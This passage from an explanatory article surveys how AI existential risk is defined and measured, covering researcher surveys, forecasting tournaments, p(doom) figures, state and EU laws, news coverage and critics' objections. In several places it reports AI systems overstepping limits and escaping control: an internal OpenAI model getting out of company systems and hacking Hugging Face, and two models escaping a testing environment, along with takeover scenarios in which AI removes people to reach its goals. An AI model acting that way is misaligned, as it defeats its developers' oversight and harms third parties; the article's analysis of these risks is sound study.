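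| Wording, 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run result | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large probabilities. The median in the third row is twice the median for a disaster from any cause, although a disaster with one specified cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. This can happen because different people answered the two questions and most of them chose round numbers. When 47% of one group and 51% of another answer 10% or more, the medians are 5% and 10%. The groups differ by only four percentage points, so a headline reporting a doubling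 of the risk would overstate the difference.

The basic question follows Bostrom's broad meaning more closely than the 2023 statement does, because it includes permanent disempowerment. But respondents give one figure for both outcomes, so nobody can tell how much of it refers to extinction. A researcher who puts extinction at 1% and disempowerment at 9% gives the same answer, 10%, as one who reverses the figures. Respondents must also decide for themselves whether a comfortable life without power would count as "severe" disempowerment.

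Critics go further in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, arguing that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Grace answers several versions of this worry in *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers were overrepresented in the sample, even though only 15% of those invited took part.

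The survey does less to answer the criticism that people are bad at putting numbers on unlikely disasters. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question came with examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers' estimates may be more stable, since they work with probabilities, and those who had thought most about AI risk gave higher figures. Still, a researcher who answered 5% might have settled on 1% or 15% after a week's thought, so the 5% is best read as a sign that the typical researcher does not dismiss the possibility.

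The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The 2023 answers predate most of the AI systems that people now use.

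### Forecasters and their thresholds

Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and reported it in 2023 in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. They defined the risks numerically, with a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The participants included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 88 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. They made their predictions, then spent months in teams trying to persuade each other.

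The AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument did little to close the gap. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record on extinction, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to a technology without precedent. Some of the experts had presumably chosen to work on AI because they already feared it. Their extinction estimate is also imprecise. Grace and colleagues give its 95% confidence interval as 0.49% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the superforecasters' range of 0.10% to 0.75%.

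Counting people makes a question easy to settle but leaves out the rest of Bostrom's definition. If machines took permanent control of the world in 2060 and kept eight billion people fed, the outcome would meet neither of the tournament's thresholds.

This makes it risky to compare the tournament's figures with other people's. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI whose goals conflict with humanity's at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, the largest part of his total of 1 in 6. That is more than three times the 3% given by the tournament's AI experts, but his figure includes permanent dystopias and runs to about 2120, while theirs covers only extinction by 2100. An expert could give 3% to extinction by 2100, another 5% to a permanent AI takeover that leaves people alive, and 2% to either happening in the following twenty years, and reach the same total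 of 1 in 10 as Ord.

Later research has used lower thresholds and wider lists of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for every risk, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The last two show that "catastrophic" now covers much more than "existential". An expert could expect a catastrophic rise in unemployment without considering human extinction, so none of these percentages should be quoted as a chance of extinction.

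"P(doom)", the most popular measure of the risk, is also the loosest. It is written as the probability of an event, but "doom" has no agreed definition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects some well-known estimates. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, Hinton 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Such figures are hard to compare because some people mean extinction and others anything very bad, some have this century in mind and others no period at all, and some assume that companies will build superintelligence while others include the chance that they won't. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

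A p(doom) can show whether someone thinks the danger is negligible, serious or overwhelming. Yampolskiy and Musk plainly disagree, whatever each means by doom, but nobody can tell from their figures whether Musk and Hinton do.

### What governments wrote

Governments took up the concern within months of the 2023 statement, but without its main word, "extinction". In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and of "unintended issues of control". It does not use the word "existential" either. Every delegation, including those that thought talk of extinction was a distraction, could accept the word "catastrophic", which the declaration does not define.

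The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk", a term also used in banking regulation. The Act defines it as a risk from the most powerful general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers extinction, but also much smaller harms. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

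The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 is more specific than the Act, and companies may sign it as a way to show that they comply with the Act. It requires signatories to assess four risks in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control is one of the central fears behind AI existential risk, but the Code does not claim that it could lead to an existential catastrophe.

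"Loss of control" has a stricter meaning in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support, than in the Code. The report uses it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when people have no clear way to regain it. Axios notes that the 2026 edition found that current systems could not cause this. In July 2026, five months after that edition appeared, an internal OpenAI model got out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Someone could reasonably call that a loss of control under the Code's wording, since OpenAI had failed to direct its model, but it would not meet the report's definition if OpenAI could simply switch the model off.

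American states have used numbers to define the risk. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing such risks.

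New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar test called "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

The low thresholds have advantages. They give courts something to count, such as 50 casualties, instead of a loss of humanity's potential, which courts cannot measure. Legislators can vote for the same bill whether they fear extinction or think it absurd, and a company can't avoid its duties by arguing that its model is very unlikely to end the world. Smaller disasters may also give warning of larger ones. A model that evaded its developer and injured 60 people would reveal a weakness, and regulators would have a chance to act before a more capable model could exploit it on a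 far greater scale. Such warnings matter most for existential risks because, as Bostrom pointed out, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens.

California's definition does not distinguish harms above its threshold by scale or permanence. It treats the death of everyone alive the same as a harm at the threshold, which is about 166 million times smaller. A company could meet its legal duties by preparing for the more probable harms in that range, such as a costly cyberattack, while doing little about human extinction.

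California's definition sets a lower threshold than existential risk, so it covers many disasters that are far from existential. It still misses some that would be existential, because the law applies only to a single incident in which a model does one of the listed things. Gradual disempowerment involves no such incident, because people lose their influence through thousands of lawful business decisions. A permanent dictatorship supported by obedient AI might never meet the test either.

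The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before Congress, would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems that show certain "precursor" traits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Like FLI's statement, it targets the technology, so nobody has to agree on a probability or a number of deaths. But the bill has to describe that technology, and a list of traits broad enough to stop superintelligence early may also cover products already on sale. The magazine Reason made that complaint in November, under a headline that said the ban would "criminalize today's AI".

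## The dispute over the label

### The headlines of 2023

Most people heard about AI existential risk from the news, where headlines have even less room for definitions than petitions do. On May 1, 2023, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whom it called "the Godfather of A.I.," had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Two days later, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported Paul Christiano's warning that AI could take over and leave many or most humans dead. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The week before, he had published more detailed estimates. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its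 future in the same period. The headline focused on the deaths, although the second figure is closer to what Bostrom meant by existential risk.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) measured how news coverage of AI changed after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. The study used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch. A program labeled the role AI played in each of 49,120 sentences, for example as the subject of a warning. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, and writers linked AI with danger more often. Search engines may favor recent articles, which would exaggerate the rise in coverage. The data stop on May 31, 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so writers were already linking AI with danger more often before most of the statement's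 coverage appeared.

Most of the AI risks reported in the news were not existential. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, behind societal harms, legal and rights problems, unsafe content and effects on thinking, and ahead only of environmental harm. They made up 6.7% of the coverage of AI's risks in North America and 9.0% in Europe. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, likewise found that three leading American dailies wrote more about current effects than about speculative futures.

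### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two of his former colleagues then publicly supported him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

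Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Fortune (2026) counted it as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023, a count that included the July letter "Pacing the Frontier". None of the others had spread like this. One difference was that Hubinger still worked at the company and was responsible for the problem he said it had no plan to solve.

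News coverage lost some of the detail. Hubinger had called the risk from existing models low, as GDN Online reported, and worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omitted both this distinction and the ten-year period. Two days after Coxon's post, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He also wrote that if people permanently lost control of superintelligence, "most people could die", which falls short of extinction.

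Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains the public's shock well. People in AI labs can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but the public hears it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The public's reading seems more natural, because researchers who mean only that they are very unsure can say so without a percentage.

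### "Similarly bad outcomes"

Marks's phrase drew a complaint from the researcher Sebastian Benthall. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad to human extinction. He used a standard formula from risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H the probability of a hazard, E the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. Benthall argued that warnings about AI leave all three unclear. He considered "AI" too vague to name a hazard and preferred the computer scientist Cal Newport's narrower description, which is unsupervised AI agents that have dangerous tools and work for long periods. The exposure might be every future human life, or human independence. On vulnerability, he argued that if the fear is that AI will help someone design a deadly virus, the direct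 hazard is the virus, and people who take it seriously should be demanding better public health institutions.

The usual answers to his question about outcomes are permanent disempowerment and permanent dictatorship. AI Impacts' survey named the first, while Marks wrote only "similarly bad". But Benthall is right that readers can't be expected to supply the missing words. Gowers avoids the problem by using "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI.

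Benthall's argument about viruses is only partly convincing. Better pandemic defenses would help regardless of who or what made the virus, and governments should want them anyway. But a hostile AI system could look for another route of attack if one were blocked, which a virus cannot do. Benthall accepts that the fear of AI dominating humanity is a different case, and calls for research on how well societies resist domination and how much AI systems depend on supply chains that people could sabotage.

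Benthall's complaint is mostly about wording. Other critics would dislike the term even if everyone defined it carefully, because of its political effects or the people and ideas associated with it. A third group accepts the term but doesn't believe the disaster will happen.

### Does it distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI systems, has called talk of extinction a diversion used by people who invest heavily in AI companies. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature argued that such talk feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. On this view, AI systems are already spreading misinformation, invading privacy and treating people unfairly.

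Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

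Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, but ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry about existential risk. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies still respond to embarrassing failures in their current products, as when Google withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. In 2024, California's Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The second premise fails if attention to one problem can increase attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

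The reply is strongest on causes. Its evidence about laws is a few examples, and Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk the following year, though he also signed one on companion chatbots two weeks later. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide better evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In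 every condition, people cared much more about the immediate harms.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It does not show how legislatures divide their limited time or foundations their limited money. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias. An experiment with headlines could not have detected that decision. The decision does not prove the critics right either, because the government justified it by citing weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not extinction. Settling the matter would require tracing grants, staff and parliamentary time over several years.

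### TESCREAL

Gebru has also attacked the ideas behind the term, together with the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who co-wrote the history of existential risk studies cited earlier. Their 2024 article in the journal First Monday analyzes what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope to transform humanity through technology, and "rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong.

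Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of a technological utopia, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They say this vision drives both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly any intellectual task, and the fear that it will kill everyone. They would prefer engineers to build systems with a narrow, defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

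Bostrom's 2002 paper gives them some support, because its category of "crunches" counts a failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe. The category includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less talented people will have more children, although Bostrom expected genetic engineering to make this problem irrelevant. People who do not want humanity to become posthuman therefore have good reason to distrust his definition.

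James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in a 2023 essay, when the acronym was already circulating. They compared the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory because it treats loosely connected and often opposed movements as a single force, and they complained that it ignores the left-wing tradition within transhumanism. Hughes was defending his own movement, but he and Sennesh were right that these movements often disagree. Some people in these circles want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and others, like Yudkowsky, want governments to ban it.

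The history of an idea also doesn't determine whether it is true. Butler and Good worried about machines long before most of these movements existed, and a person can fear death by AI without having any opinion about posthumans. The criticism is stronger against the broad meaning of "existential", because any claim that humanity's potential has been destroyed depends on someone's view of a good future. Writers can reduce the problem by naming the outcome they have in mind.

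### Hype and regulatory capture

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. If governments required a license to build powerful models, established companies could afford one and small rivals might not. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion was reasonable, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed such licenses to the US Senate that May.

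By September 2026 the companies had another motive. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and many people dismissed Hubinger's post as a blunder or as what Axios called "fear marketing". The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of it could be "PR and marketing", but in the same interview she pleaded with investors not to buy shares in a company with such values. Her plea gives some reason to doubt that the post was an advertisement.

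The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. As a result, he says, journalists treat its employees as the natural authorities on whether humanity will survive. He notes that when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", a BBC presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." Some research on the press fits his account. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study which found that three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil tended to present AI's advance as inevitable.

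Ball is right about the interviews. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on epidemics, war or the collapse of states, and reporters should interview people who are. His claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to defend. He mentions Bostrom's book and Hawking's warnings, and Bostrom's first paper on the subject appeared 13 years before OpenAI was founded. Many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics with no AI company to promote, and Hinton had already left Google. They may have had other interests, such as grants and attention, but Ng's theory does not explain why they signed.

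People who make the charge of hype also tend to assume that a belief cannot be both sincere and useful to the person who holds it. Benthall notes that fear of existential risk helped motivate many founders of today's AI companies. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming and could kill everyone may conclude that a careful company should build it first, and that belief is very convenient for the company. Ball seems to accept that a belief can be both sincere and useful when he writes that the technology giants now appear to believe their own myth.

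Ng's worry about regulation is easier to test, because we can see which companies a law burdens. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the law he signed in 2025 puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. California's experience therefore gives little support to the capture theory. A national licensing system could turn out differently, so Ng's worry would still be relevant there.

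### Is the hypothesis too implausible?

The best-known public argument about the hypothesis itself took place in Toronto in June 2023. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, put forward the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. The organizers award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won. Like the 2023 statement, the motion gave no probability or date.

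LeCun argues that a wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so engineers need not build it into machines. He expects them to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. In 2024 he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." and said that researchers first needed a hint of how to design something smarter than a house cat. In an interview that year, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong.

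Gowers once held a similar view. In January 2025 he spent three hours telling Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now puts his old objections in the "bottom layer" of the debate, among the arguments that occur to people first and already have well-known answers. The usual answer is that a machine needs only a goal and the ability to plan, not emotions or a lust for power. Hinton gave Ma (2026) a version of this answer in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, saying that AI systems try above all to achieve the goals people give them and may work out subgoals that require getting rid of people. Mitchell's point has the same problem as Hibbard's objection about the smileys, because a machine can understand what people value and still pursue something else.

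These answers show only that the disaster is possible, and LeCun could still be right that engineers will find and fix dangerous goals as they go. But his comparison with a cat is outdated, because AI systems have since become far more autonomous and much better at hacking. Fortune reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment before the July letter. Anyone who still thinks the risk is negligible can no longer assume that very capable machines are far off, and needs to argue that people will keep control of them.

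Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, responded to the September coverage with a post titled "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". The title rejects a prediction that neither Coxon nor Hubinger had made. Coxon wrote that people in the industry believe AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within ten years. A person can agree with the title and still want much stricter control of AI. Marcus himself signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

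A low probability is also no reason to reject the label. LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Asteroid impacts are a standard example of an existential risk, even though Ord estimates only about a one in a million chance that one will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. If LeCun is right, AI would still count as an existential risk, though one of the least likely.
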